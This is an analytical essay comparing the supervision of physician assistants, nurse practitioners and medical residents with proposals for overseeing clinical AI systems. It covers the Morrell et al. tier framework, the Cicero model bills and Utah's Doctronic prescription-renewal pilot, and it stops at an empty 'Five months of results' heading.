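# Clinical supervision and delegated practice as models for overseeing AI

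## How delegated practice works in medicine and psychotherapy

In delegated practice, one practitioner (the supervisee) gives care under the authority of another (the supervisor), who keeps some responsibility for it. A lot of ordinary medicine works this way. The doctor treating a patient at a teaching hospital is often still in training, and a patient at a family clinic may go years without meeting the physician who is responsible for the treatment.

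Lawmakers, researchers and companies now propose to put AI systems in the supervisee's role. To judge that idea, we need to know fairly exactly what supervision among people involves, and our knowledge of it is incomplete.

### Who supervises whom

The best-known example of delegated practice is a resident working under an attending physician. A resident has a medical degree and is spending several years training in a specialty, while the attending is the fully qualified physician in charge of the patient.

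Nurse practitioners (NPs) are nurses with graduate training who diagnose and treat patients. Physician assistants, also called physician associates (PAs), do similar work after a shorter medical training than a physician's. State law determines how much physician oversight each profession needs. For NPs, requirements range from no oversight to a ban on practicing without a supervising physician, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) in *Legal Requirements for Physicians Supervising Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants*.

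In the operating room, an anesthesiologist (a physician) may oversee nurse anesthetists, who give the anesthetic and monitor the patient during surgery. In psychotherapy, the supervisee is typically an associate, who has the degree but not yet the license and must see clients for a set number of hours under a licensed therapist. The supervisor is seldom in the room and hears about many of the sessions only from the associate.

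Medical residents and associate therapists work under supervision until they finish training, but a physician assistant or nurse anesthetist may work under a physician for a whole career. Career-long supervision is the closer match for AI, since an AI system has no set date when its supervision ends.

### One prescription, from authority to complaint

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a PA at a Texas clinic sees a 58-year-old man whose blood pressure has stayed around 155/95 over several visits, and she starts him on lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. She has missed that he also takes a diuretic that, combined with lisinopril, can raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels.

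Under the Texas Occupations Code's *Prescriptive Authority Agreement* (2024), a physician may delegate prescribing to a physician assistant (PA) or an advanced practice nurse who works under adequate supervision, on the terms of an agreement between them. An agreement like this between a physician and a nurse practitioner is usually called a collaborative agreement. According to the Texas Medical Association's *Protocols and Prescriptive Authority Agreements*, the agreement must identify the categories of drugs that the PA may or may not prescribe and include one plan for consultation and referral and another for emergencies. This illustrates the first part of delegated practice, *scope*, which is the set of tasks that a practitioner is legally allowed to perform.

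Scope limits the supervisor as well. Under AAFP's *Guidelines on the Supervision of Non-Physician Clinicians (NPCs)* (2019), delegated tasks must fall within the physician's own scope of practice, so a geriatrician would be a poor choice to supervise someone who mostly treats children. AAFP has a stake here, since it wants physicians to supervise NPs and PAs even in states that have dropped the requirement. But it acknowledges that no written protocol can cover every clinical situation, and says the physician and PA also need a clear understanding of when the PA must consult the physician at once. A list of drug categories would put lisinopril within the PA's scope but wouldn't specify that she should call the physician about a patient whose other pills interact with it.

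How closely a physician checks a physician assistant's (PA's) work may depend on the PA's experience. In Pennsylvania, the supervising physician must countersign all of a new PA's patient records within ten days for the first 12 months of practice (*63 Pa. Stat. § 422.13*). After that, the written agreement between the two sets the requirement. Full countersignature returns for the first year in a new specialty, so an orthopedic PA with ten years' experience is subject to it again when she moves to cardiology. This is a form of *staged autonomy*, in which review loosens step by step as a supervisee shows reliable performance. Pennsylvania's version is crude because it relies on time served, so the statutory requirement for full review ends after 12 months regardless of how many errors the physician found.

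A physician also has limited time, which is the reason for a *supervision ratio*, a cap on how many supervisees (or cases) one supervisor may oversee at a time. In 2021, Pennsylvania raised its cap from four PAs per physician to six, and the same law dropped the requirement that the physician be on site. The PAs' professional association, AAPA, listed both changes as improvements in *Pennsylvania Governor Signs Law Giving PAs Prominent Role in Regulation* (2021). If six first-year PAs each saw 20 patients a day, the physician would have 120 records a day to countersign, which would take four hours at two minutes a record.

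The man in Texas is now taking his tablets, and the next part of the process is *review*. The agreement must describe a quality plan with chart review and periodic meetings, but under Section 157.0512 of the Texas Occupations Code, the physician and the PA decide how many charts to review. The Texas Medical Board tells physicians that the meetings are compulsory even when the two work in the same building. Whether the physician ever opens this man's chart therefore depends on how many charts the two agreed to review and which ones are selected.

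Now suppose nobody opens it, the man lands in the hospital with a disturbed heart rhythm, and he complains to the state's PA board. Under Section 157.0513 of the Texas Occupations Code, if that board investigates the PA and notifies the Texas Medical Board, the medical board may investigate the physician too, because the two are parties to the same agreement. The Pennsylvania Statutes directly make the supervising physician responsible for the PA's medical work. This is *liability*, the last of the five parts, and a disciplinary case is only one form of it. The man might also sue for damages, and courts have several doctrines for deciding whether a supervisor must pay.

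### Where the supervisor has to be

Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, has separate rules on how near the physician must be while the PA works, because it pays for some services only if a supervisor was close enough. The basic definitions are in a federal regulation, *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

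| Level | Where the supervisor must be | Does live video count as presence? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anywhere, as long as the procedure runs under the physician's overall direction and control | Presence is unnecessary |
| Direct | In the office suite and immediately available throughout, though not in the room | Yes, for most services |
| Personal | In the room during the procedure | No |

The middle level, direct supervision, is slightly looser in hospitals. eCFR's *Hospital or CAH diagnostic services furnished to outpatients* requires the supervisor to be immediately available but doesn't mention an office suite. NPs, PAs and nurse anesthetists may also supervise these tests where state law allows, so the same person can be a supervisee in one relationship and a supervisor in another. The required level can also be lower when the person doing the work is more qualified. For example,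 some tests that normally need a physician in the room need only direct supervision when a certified radiologist assistant performs them.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, first let supervisors appear by video in March 2020 as a pandemic measure. It extended the rule repeatedly after good feedback about access and staffing, then made it permanent on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Morgan Lewis recounts in *Virtual Direct Supervision Allowed for Incident to Medicare Billing* (2026). An audio-only call does not qualify, and supervisors cannot appear by video for procedures with a "010" or "090" surgery indicator, which marks operations whose price includes 10 or 90 days of follow-up care.

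CMS is stricter about residents. According to CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025), a teaching physician may be virtually present only during a three-way telehealth visit, with patient, resident and teacher all in different places. In July 2026, CMS proposed for 2027 that either the teacher or the resident could be in the room with the patient while the other joined by video, as the Association of American Medical Colleges reported in *The CMS Releases CY27 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule*. CMS's own outline, *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), lists no change to the definition of direct supervision.

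These are payment rules, and they define supervision by the physician's distance from the patient. A physician can meet the definition of direct supervision over a video link without reading any charts. Distance is probably the least useful thing to regulate for software that can treat patients in 50 towns at once. It matters more whether a person looks at a decision before the patient acts on it.

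### Checking before, checking after, and what to count

Prospective review checks a decision before it takes effect, and retrospective review checks it afterwards. Pennsylvania's first-year countersignature is retrospective because the physician has ten days to sign, and a patient on a daily tablet could have taken ten by then. Sampling review is retrospective review of a chosen fraction of cases, as in the Texas agreement. Pennsylvania's statute also had a sampling rule, since deleted, under which the physician selected records by written criteria, in a number "sufficient to assure adequate review." Justia reproduces the deleted wording.

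Google's g-AMIE is the most developed attempt to apply prospective review to an AI system. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the system, which is modeled on physicians' oversight of NPs and PAs. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text chat, while a second AI component checks each reply and removes any individualized medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews the transcript, note and draft side by side, makes any necessary edits, and either approves the message or follows up with the patient directly, so the patient gets no diagnosis or plan until the physician has approved one.

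The team tested this with patient actors in 60 scenarios. A group of NPs and PAs and a group of early-career physicians did the same interviews under the same ban on giving advice. g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the final decisions, after the overseeing physician's edits, were also better. The researchers caution that the set-up does not match how clinicians normally work and probably understates their ability.

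The quality of the final decision is worth measuring, but it depends on both how good the draft was and how much the physician fixed. A very good draft can score well even if the reviewer was inattentive. Judging the reviewer requires the catch rate, which is the share of the supervisee's errors that the supervisor detects and corrects. The agreement rate is a different measure and much easier to obtain. It is the share of the supervisee's decisions, right or wrong, that the supervisor approves.

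The two can come apart completely. Say a PA writes 1,000 prescriptions and 50 of them contain an error:

- Dr. A sends back 50 prescriptions, and they are exactly the 50 bad ones. Her agreement rate is 95% and her catch rate is 100%.
- Dr. B also sends back 50, but 40 of those were fine and only 10 were bad. His agreement rate is 95% and his catch rate is 20%.
- Dr. C approves everything without looking. Her agreement rate is 100% and her catch rate is zero.

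A 95% agreement rate between physicians and an AI system doesn't show whether the physicians were actually checking its work. The agreement rate can be calculated from the approval log alone, but measuring the catch rate, the share of errors that the physicians caught, requires knowing where the errors are. That takes either an independent second review of the same cases or seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the review queue on purpose.

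A physician who reads a random 10% of the charts will catch only about 10% of the errors, even if she misses nothing in the charts she reads. Sampling is better at revealing repeated mistakes. If the PA overlooks the same drug interaction in 20 different patients, the chance that at least one of their charts is in the sample is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Finding one does little for the other patients already affected, but it gives the physician a chance to prevent the same mistake in future patients.

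### Protecting the patient and training the supervisee

Stopping the 21st case depends on the PA learning from the correction. Supervision of people usually serves two purposes at once. It protects the patient whose chart is under review, and it trains the supervisee, so that a PA who hears about the lisinopril mistake checks for that diuretic from then on, including in patients whose charts no physician will review. Training also makes heavy early review practical, because supervisees need less review as they improve.

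It is doubtful whether supervising an AI system also trains it. A model's parameters normally stay fixed until the developer trains a new version, so a physician who corrects a g-AMIE draft fixes only that message. The clinic can add a standing instruction, though this may not work. Without one, the same model can repeat the mistake an hour later with another physician's patient. If the correction reaches the developer and the developer acts on it, every copy of the system can improve at once, a wider benefit than correcting a resident can bring. The learning therefore depends on the developer, a company with no counterpart in the agreement between a physician and a PA.

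### The proposal

An oversight mandate is a legal rule that requires people to supervise an AI system. A mandate that requires "human oversight" and stops there would be satisfied by Dr. C. The proposal at issue is that the five parts of delegated practice could give such a mandate some content. For an AI system that prescribes blood pressure drugs, lawmakers would have to settle roughly the following:

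- Scope: which drugs and which patients, and what makes the system stop and call a person.
- Staged autonomy: what record of performance loosens the review, and what tightens it again (a new version of the model, for instance).
- Ratio: how many cases one reviewer may take on in an hour. A cap on the number of supervisees means little when a single supervisee can see thousands of patients.
- Review: before or after the patient gets the drug, what fraction of cases, and who picks them.
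- Liability: who answers for a bad prescription, among the reviewer, the clinic and the developer.

The rules for human clinicians give one reason for caution. Vedadi and colleagues looked for a procedure to copy and found that physician oversight of NPs and PAs has no standard protocol and varies by jurisdiction and even by individual preference. Texas lets the two people whose work is under review decide how many charts to check. Pennsylvania's audit covers only paperwork, a tenth of the written agreements, and under the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's guidance an agreement becomes void if nobody corrects it within two weeks. A legislature that copied these rules word for word would get five headings, several of which leave the details to the parties.

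## Which tasks may be delegated

Several layers of rules define a nurse practitioner's (NP's) scope of practice, and each layer can narrow but not widen the one above it. A state statute sets the outer limit, and the state nursing board makes more detailed rules under it. In many states, the NP's written agreement with a physician further narrows the NP's tasks and drug list. Some tasks are prohibited regardless of the agreement.

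Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, give Arkansas as an example of such an exclusion. Written agreements there could not let an NP prescribe controlled substances such as opioids, however much the physician trusted her. They cite the nursing board's chapter on "registered nurse practitioners", so the ban may not have applied to every kind of NP in the state.

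### Three regimes for nurse practitioners

The American Association of Nurse Practitioners sorts state laws into three groups. Morrell and colleagues took one state to represent each, using the rules in force in 2021 and 2022:

- Full practice (Massachusetts): NPs diagnose, treat and prescribe without physician oversight, though they still answer to the nursing board.
- Reduced practice (Arkansas): NPs need a collaborative agreement with a physician, and the two work on roughly equal terms.
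- Restricted practice (Florida): NPs are subordinate to a physician, who delegates authority to them, and they may do only what a written supervisory protocol lists.

These labels simplify the actual laws. Morrell and colleagues left out passages of the Massachusetts and Florida rules that didn't fit the category. Even full practice states limit some higher-risk activities. Reduced and restricted practice can also be hard to tell apart, because much depends on what each physician and NP write into their agreement.

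### From nurse practitioners to AI products

Morrell and colleagues proposed treating AI products that diagnose and treat patients on their own as "physician extenders", a term that covers nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates such products as medical devices and relies partly on reports of harm after they reach the market. The FDA estimates that people report only 0.5% of device incidents. A physician who watches the product at work might notice more incidents and prevent some of the harm.

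Their framework converts the NP rules into AI rules one at a time:

| Tier | Rule for NPs | Rule for the AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | May practice in the clinical categories in which they hold certification | May perform only the functions, in only the patient groups, for which the FDA has permitted marketing |
| Collaborative | May perform acts that the nursing board approves | Same FDA limit |
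| Collaborative | Need a collaborative agreement with a physician, kept on site | Needs a protocol with a physician who works at the practice, shares the product's specialty and has trained to oversee it. The protocol sets the form of oversight and which functions are on or off |
| Collaborative | After complaints, the medical board may review whether the physician and NP can manage their duties | A regulator may revoke the protocol and, if necessary, the physician's authority to enter into one |
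| Supervisory | May practice in the clinical categories in which they hold certification | Same FDA limit |
| Supervisory | Need a supervisory protocol and may do only what it lists | Same protocol requirements as in the collaborative tier |
| Supervisory | The physician maintains supervision over the course of treatment | A physician reviews every diagnosis, treatment and prescription before it takes effect |
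| Supervisory | Practicing beyond their scope is grounds for discipline | Same power to revoke |
| Any (products that keep learning) | No equivalent | The FDA reviews the product again, and may change its tier, if an update goes beyond the changes planned in advance and leads to a new intended use |

The supervisory tier is stricter than the Florida rule it is based on. The rule requires a physician to direct treatment, which is much less than approving each prescription in advance. Morrell and colleagues turned this into a requirement to review everything in advance, so an AI product in this tier would have far less freedom than a Florida nurse practitioner.

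Their example is a product that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. In the collaborative tier, the physician might review every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child. In the supervisory tier, she would have to review every prescription.

The on/off switches are probably the best idea in the framework. A physician could use them to let a product treat ordinary high blood pressure on its own but require a physician's involvement when the patient has recently had a heart attack. Manufacturers would have to build the switches, and the FDA could refuse to allow products without them. Rules limiting what human clinicians may do, such as the drug categories in the Texas PA's agreement, are much less precise. A switch could stop an AI system from prescribing lisinopril to anyone whose record shows the diuretic that the PA missed, but it would fail if the record was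 out of date.

The FDA would assign the tiers, starting from an international risk scale for medical software. Products for non-serious conditions could run independently, products for serious conditions would need at least the collaborative tier, and products for critical conditions would always need the supervisory tier. Good evidence would be a reason for less oversight, and training data that doesn't match the intended patients would be a reason for more. Morrell and colleagues give no method for weighing these factors against each other.

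It's also unclear who would revoke a bad protocol. The paper suggests state medical boards, but questions whether they would want the job or be able to do it. Alternatively, Medicare's administrators could make a proper protocol a condition of payment, so that a physician who billed without one could face a federal fraud claim.

The rule on updates has a gap because it applies only when an unplanned change leads to a new intended use. An update that made the product worse at diagnosing ear infections without changing its intended use would leave it in the same tier.

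### Three assumptions behind the tiers

Morrell and colleagues assume that independent AI, like independent NPs, would increase access to care and use of it, and lower costs. A systematic review by Yang and colleagues found better access without a loss of quality in states where NPs have full practice authority. The cost argument is harder to apply to AI. Some of the savings from NPs may reflect their reimbursement at 85% of the physician rate, and nobody knows yet what insurers would pay for AI care. Software can treat many patients at once, so access could improve more than it does with NPs, but a repeated mistake would spread just as fast.

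There is little practical evidence about AI working independently. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in Utah, where an AI system from the company Doctronic helps renew prescriptions, a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request in November 2026. This arrangement can't show what happens when no practitioner authorizes the requests.

Morrell and colleagues also assume that some physician oversight will be necessary for safety, especially when a product is new. That's reasonable, but their framework depends on the oversight being effective. If physicians approve everything without reading it, the supervisory tier is no safer than the independent tier. Effectiveness depends on the share of errors physicians catch, and the paper cites no measurements of this for physicians overseeing either nurse practitioners or AI.

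The remaining assumption is that a physician will be available almost everywhere the products are used, if only behind the scenes of a website or a pharmacy kiosk. This assumption seems the weakest, because the usual argument for autonomous AI is that there aren't enough physicians, and the framework calls for one with the right specialty and extra training. For example, a rural clinic that wants an AI dermatologist because it can't find a human one would still need a human dermatologist to oversee the AI.

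### Model bills that license AI as a provider

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, proposes a different answer to the same shortage. It writes model bills, which are templates for state legislators to introduce. *The AI Medical Services Act* dates from January 2026, and *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is its August revision. Under both, the state licenses a company as a new kind of health care provider that delivers care through AI. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which produces model policies with state lawmakers, posted a draft called the *Clinical AI Services Act* that matches the August text almost word for word.

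| | January 2026 (Cicero) | August 2026 (Cicero) and ALEC draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised autonomous AI | Generates and carries out a clinical action under a licensed person who can intervene | Carries out a clinical action under a licensed person who can intervene |
| Fully autonomous AI | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes with no need for supervision of each case | Same |
| Who issues licenses | A board of 11 | A state official, advised by a board of 9 |
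| Votes needed to restrict AI's scope | Two-thirds, so 8 of 11 | Two-thirds, so 6 of 9 |

The definition of supervised AI is very loose. The August wording describes the supervisor as someone "who retains intervening ability" and does not mention reviewing the AI's work, so a physician who could stop a prescription but never opens one would qualify. The definition is closer to Morrell and colleagues' collaborative tier than to their supervisory one, but it lacks the written protocol that defines the collaborative tier.

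Utah's draft law of November 24, 2026 defines review more strictly. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), "meaningful review" requires a licensed provider to evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches the patient. The same AI system, operating the same way, could therefore be "supervised" in a state that adopted Cicero's bill and lack meaningful review in Utah.

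Four members can block a restriction under either version, because the remaining 7 of 11 or 5 of 9 votes fall short of the required supermajority. Both boards reserve four seats for members with expertise in fields such as health technology, AI, patient safety and regulation. A governor could fill all four with people from the technology side, who could then defeat any new general rule that narrowed what AI may do. Even if a restriction has enough votes, the state must produce written findings that substantial evidence supports it and that no less restrictive option would do. A rule that widens AI's scope requires neither a supermajority nor these findings.

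NPs in the reduced and restricted regimes may do what their agreement or protocol allows. Cicero reverses this by treating AI services within the act's scope as "presumed authorized" until someone identifies a specific safety risk backed by data. But AI providers can't prescribe controlled substances, and during a provisional period, normally two years, the state can cap patient numbers, restrict an AI service to certain conditions or require physicians to check a set number of cases. The January version let the board keep such limits afterwards under a "restricted full license", which the August text omits.

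Both Cicero versions also include an odd exception to the caps on patient numbers and location. The caps don't apply to patients who consent if a physician attests that they are in high need, a group that includes people with a terminal illness. These patients would get earlier access to the AI, whereas Morrell and colleagues would give the sickest patients the most physician oversight.

Iowa legislators introduced the January text, including the two-thirds rule, as *House Study Bill 766* (2026). It went to committee on March 18, according to BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that neither that bill nor a similar one in Idaho passed. Cicero posted another revision in September. The draft is not on the list of 74 model policies that ALEC approved at its 2026 annual meeting.

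The federal Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA approves it. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona sponsored the bill, which went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in January 2025, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The bill lapses if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. State bills can't fully replace it, since Cicero's text disclaims any power to authorize what federal law expressly prohibits.

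### Uneven competence

A nurse practitioner's certification can cover a whole category of patients because her training makes her skills fairly predictable. Someone who has learned to treat high blood pressure has also learned how the drugs affect the kidneys. If she handles the cases an examiner picks, she will probably manage similar cases the examiner left out.

The main objection to borrowing scope rules for AI is that an AI system's good score on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on a closely related one. A system might be excellent at choosing a blood pressure drug yet miss that two entries on a medication list are the same drug under different names, even though a clinician would find spotting the duplicate much easier than choosing the drug. The same problem arises across patients because, as Morrell and colleagues point out, a product can perform worse for groups that were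 scarce in its training data.

The obvious reply is to authorize each function separately, on evidence about that function, instead of assuming that competence carries over from other functions. People who disagree on much else seem to accept this. Morrell and colleagues build separate authorization into the FDA limit and the switches. Cicero's scope test is whether an act fits the model's validated specifications and meets the standard of care for that specific task. According to Nonalgorithmic, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework in October 2026 that would authorize an AI system for "a defined clinical capacity".

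Gathering that much evidence would be expensive, but not absurd for a product that will treat millions of people. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if a system makes no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below 1%. A product with 20 functions and 10 patient groups has 200 combinations, so testing each to that standard would take 60,000 cases. An NP who sees 20 patients a day would need more than 12 years to see that many. Software could handle them in weeks, but a physician would need 2,000 hours to check its answers at two minutes a case.

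The harder problem is that patients' needs don't divide neatly by function. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the Doctronic program, arguing that even renewing an existing prescription, which seems about as narrow as a medical task can be, requires a fresh clinical assessment. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, made a similar point to Tanner: a patient's lab results might call for a change to the medication. If so, renewing a prescription includes deciding whether the patient should still be taking it, which is a much broader skill.

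Limiting an AI system to specific functions works best when ordinary software can check the boundary, such as an age limit, a banned drug combination or a lab value above some threshold. It works badly for a boundary like "uncomplicated cases only", because deciding that a case is uncomplicated is itself a diagnosis, and the system would need the broad competence that the narrow scope was supposed to make unnecessary.

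### Patients or professions

Critics have long suspected that some scope rules exist because physicians earn money from the work the rules reserve for them. Cicero's bills reflect this suspicion. The August text contrasts protecting public health with protecting "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions", and the supermajority requirement is meant to prevent what Cicero calls "turf wars".

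The evidence on nurse practitioners partly supports the charge. If states can drop physician oversight without a loss of quality, as Yang and colleagues concluded, it's fair to ask what purpose the requirement served. Morrell and colleagues note that states have generally loosened their rules for nurse practitioners as this kind of evidence has built up.

The AMA maintains that NPs can't practice safely without physicians, and it has taken a similar position on AI. Its policy, set out in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, is that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. At its 2026 annual meeting, members voted to oppose substituting autonomous or semiautonomous AI for physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. The AMA is an interested party, but it could still be right. The Utah board's objection to automated renewals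 is a specific claim about patient safety that evidence could settle, regardless of who benefits.

The other side has interests too. Nonalgorithmic, a publication by the physician Azra Bihorac, points out that Cicero's cap on damages, two-thirds rule and insurance mandates plainly benefit AI companies. Cicero's *Unleashing Clinical AI* openly promotes the bill as offering legal certainty for investors and openings for startups. Licensing could even protect the AI companies that enter the market first. ALEC's own AI policy toolkit warned that broad licensing regimes can raise barriers to entry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit*, although ALEC has the licensing draft on its website.

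The NP studies can't settle the argument for AI, because they concern people who went through graduate training and passed licensing exams. They show at most that physician oversight adds little on top of that. Reaching the same conclusion about an AI system would require evidence from its own record. Cicero partly accepts this, since a company must match human performance benchmarks to get a full license. But if the state takes more than 90 days to decide on a complete application (120 if it needs an ethics review), the company automatically gets a provisional license for up to 90 days, based on its own sworn statement that it meets the minimum requirements.

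## From checking every case to spot checks

Supervisors give medical residents independence one task at a time, after watching them do that task, and can take it back the next day. Utah has set up a roughly similar system for AI that prescribes drugs, in which physicians check every case at first and only a sample later.

### How residents earn independence

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits US residency programs, recognizes three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the attending is present for the key parts of the encounter or watches live by video. (This is stricter than Medicare's "direct supervision", which only requires the physician to be in the office suite.) Under indirect supervision, the attending is elsewhere but can advise immediately and step in if necessary. Under oversight, the attending reviews the care afterwards and gives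 feedback.

One resident can work at all three levels on the same day. She might admit patients with pneumonia while the attending is at home, but still need the attending beside her to put a catheter into a neck vein. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed dividing a specialty into "entrustable professional activities", units of work that a supervisor can hand over once the resident has shown she can do them. For each activity, the resident moves through five stages: watching, acting with the supervisor in the room, acting with the supervisor close by, acting alone, and supervising others.

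Some entrustment decisions are informal, as when an attending decides at midnight whether a resident can handle a particular patient. For formal decisions, a faculty committee reads evaluations from many supervisors. Both kinds require more than a good success rate. A skilled resident who never calls for help is dangerous, so attendings also watch whether she recognizes when a case is beyond her ability.

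A resident can be a licensed physician while an attending still stands next to her when she places a neck catheter. Under the Utah Code, a resident in her second or third year can hold a physician's license after 12 months of training, if she stays in a residency program and agrees in advance to surrender the license without the usual proceedings.

### A license for software

In November 2025, Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra proposed putting clinical AI through a similar process. A system would first pass exams and then treat patients under supervision. If that went well, it would get a license limited to certain uses. The license would have to be renewed, and a regulator could restrict or revoke it as discipline. Shachar also worked with Morrell and Weiss on the tier framework, in which the FDA places a product in a tier mainly by risk, whereas under the licensing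 proposal a product advances by passing each stage. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes a separate article in which Bressman argues that medicine standardized its training to protect patients from "unproven practitioners".

This scheme would have to rely mainly on supervised deployment. Language models have been passing practice versions of the US medical licensing exam since 2023, so an exam would keep few of them out. Renewal matters more for software than for physicians, because a product may have changed almost completely between passing and coming up for renewal. But supervised deployment can't be an effective safeguard until someone decides how many cases physicians must check and what result is good enough. Utah has had to decide both in contracts with companies.

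### The Doctronic agreement

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signaled that it didn't plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore operates without a license, under a promise from the state's licensing division not to take enforcement action as long as the company keeps to the terms.

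The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains those terms. A patient who is running out of a drug proves her identity online and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for a newer prescription. It then asks her what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests. If a renewal looks appropriate, the system sends the pharmacy one for 30, 60 or 90 days and tells the pharmacist that it came from an AI.

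The AI may renew only drugs on an approved list. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. The AI must escalate a case to a physician if the records conflict, the case is too complex, or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

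The review has three phases:

- Phase one: physicians check every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- Phase two: physicians check every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
- Phase three: physicians check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

The posted document containing these rules has "DRAFT" in its heading, which has caused some confusion, but it is the actual contract. The office's director, Zach Boyd, and Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, signed it electronically on October 23, 2025, and the last of the three signatures followed a day later. The state labels the file as the final agreement.

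A bigger discrepancy concerns how the first 250 cases are counted. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI could work alone in that class. Under the contract, the requirement is for the first 250 patients in total, and the health law scholar Michelle Mello describes it the same way (Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). That requirement applies unless the parties have since amended the contract in writing.

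This greatly affects how much phase one can show. The drug list covers at least nine classes, so requiring 250 reviews per class would have meant at least 2,250 reviews. Mello counts 192 drugs on the list, so 250 patients in total averages about 1.3 per drug. In practice a few popular drugs would get dozens of reviews, and many others would get none before the AI started renewing them without a physician's prior approval.

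The accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases, but under the contract, physicians review every case.

The contract also sets no score for ending phase one, though Doctronic has to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, how often the AI approves a renewal and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Pennsylvania's rule for new PAs is based on months served, whereas Doctronic's contract uses the number of patients served and leaves the state free to judge the results as it likes.

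### The medical board objects

In a letter of April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. It wanted a fresh assessment at each refill, which includes adjusting the dose, looking for side effects and checking that the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

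The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its main reason was that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that it received monthly reports and could modify or cancel the pilot, and reminded the board of its advisory role. Relations have apparently improved since then. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that his office and the board have set up a joint working group.

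The state's reason supports phase one reasonably well, assuming the physicians check properly, but it doesn't support phase three, which is the program's goal. The state's better argument is that the AI does carry out an assessment, using the questions listed in the contract. So the real disagreement is whether a patient's answers and a prescription record provide enough information for that assessment.

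Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued in a letter to the state that renewals need individual judgment about overdue lab work, new side effects and newly added drugs. It cited a New England Journal of Medicine article by Sara Gerke and colleagues, who treat the pilot as a case of autonomous AI managing patient care and stress therapy monitoring and dose adjustment. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the medical board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

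The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from May, concedes much of this. It says Surescripts may not show lab values, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a discharge note recording that a hospital stopped the drug. It acknowledges that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's patients have. But it argues that ordinary care is often no better. Covering physicians approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills of many drugs without the prescriber's authorization.

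The comparison is fair, but it creates a problem for the review phases. If the physician who checks a renewal sees only what the AI collected, any information the AI lacks, such as a kidney result, will be missing from the physician's review too. Physicians and the AI could then show excellent agreement in phase one while missing the same patients.

The office decided not to require health records, because roughly a fifth of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if they declined. It also proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and requiring physician visits or lab results for some blood thinners, steroids and one diuretic. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later listed one drug as removed.

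The memo appears to be wrong in saying that the drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes levothyroxine, lisinopril and spironolactone, and physicians normally order periodic blood tests for all three. Lisinopril with spironolactone is also the kind of combination that the PA in Texas overlooked. Doctronic's system may well detect this combination because it asks about other medicines, but it would be less likely to detect rising potassium in a patient who is unaware of it.

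### Five months of results

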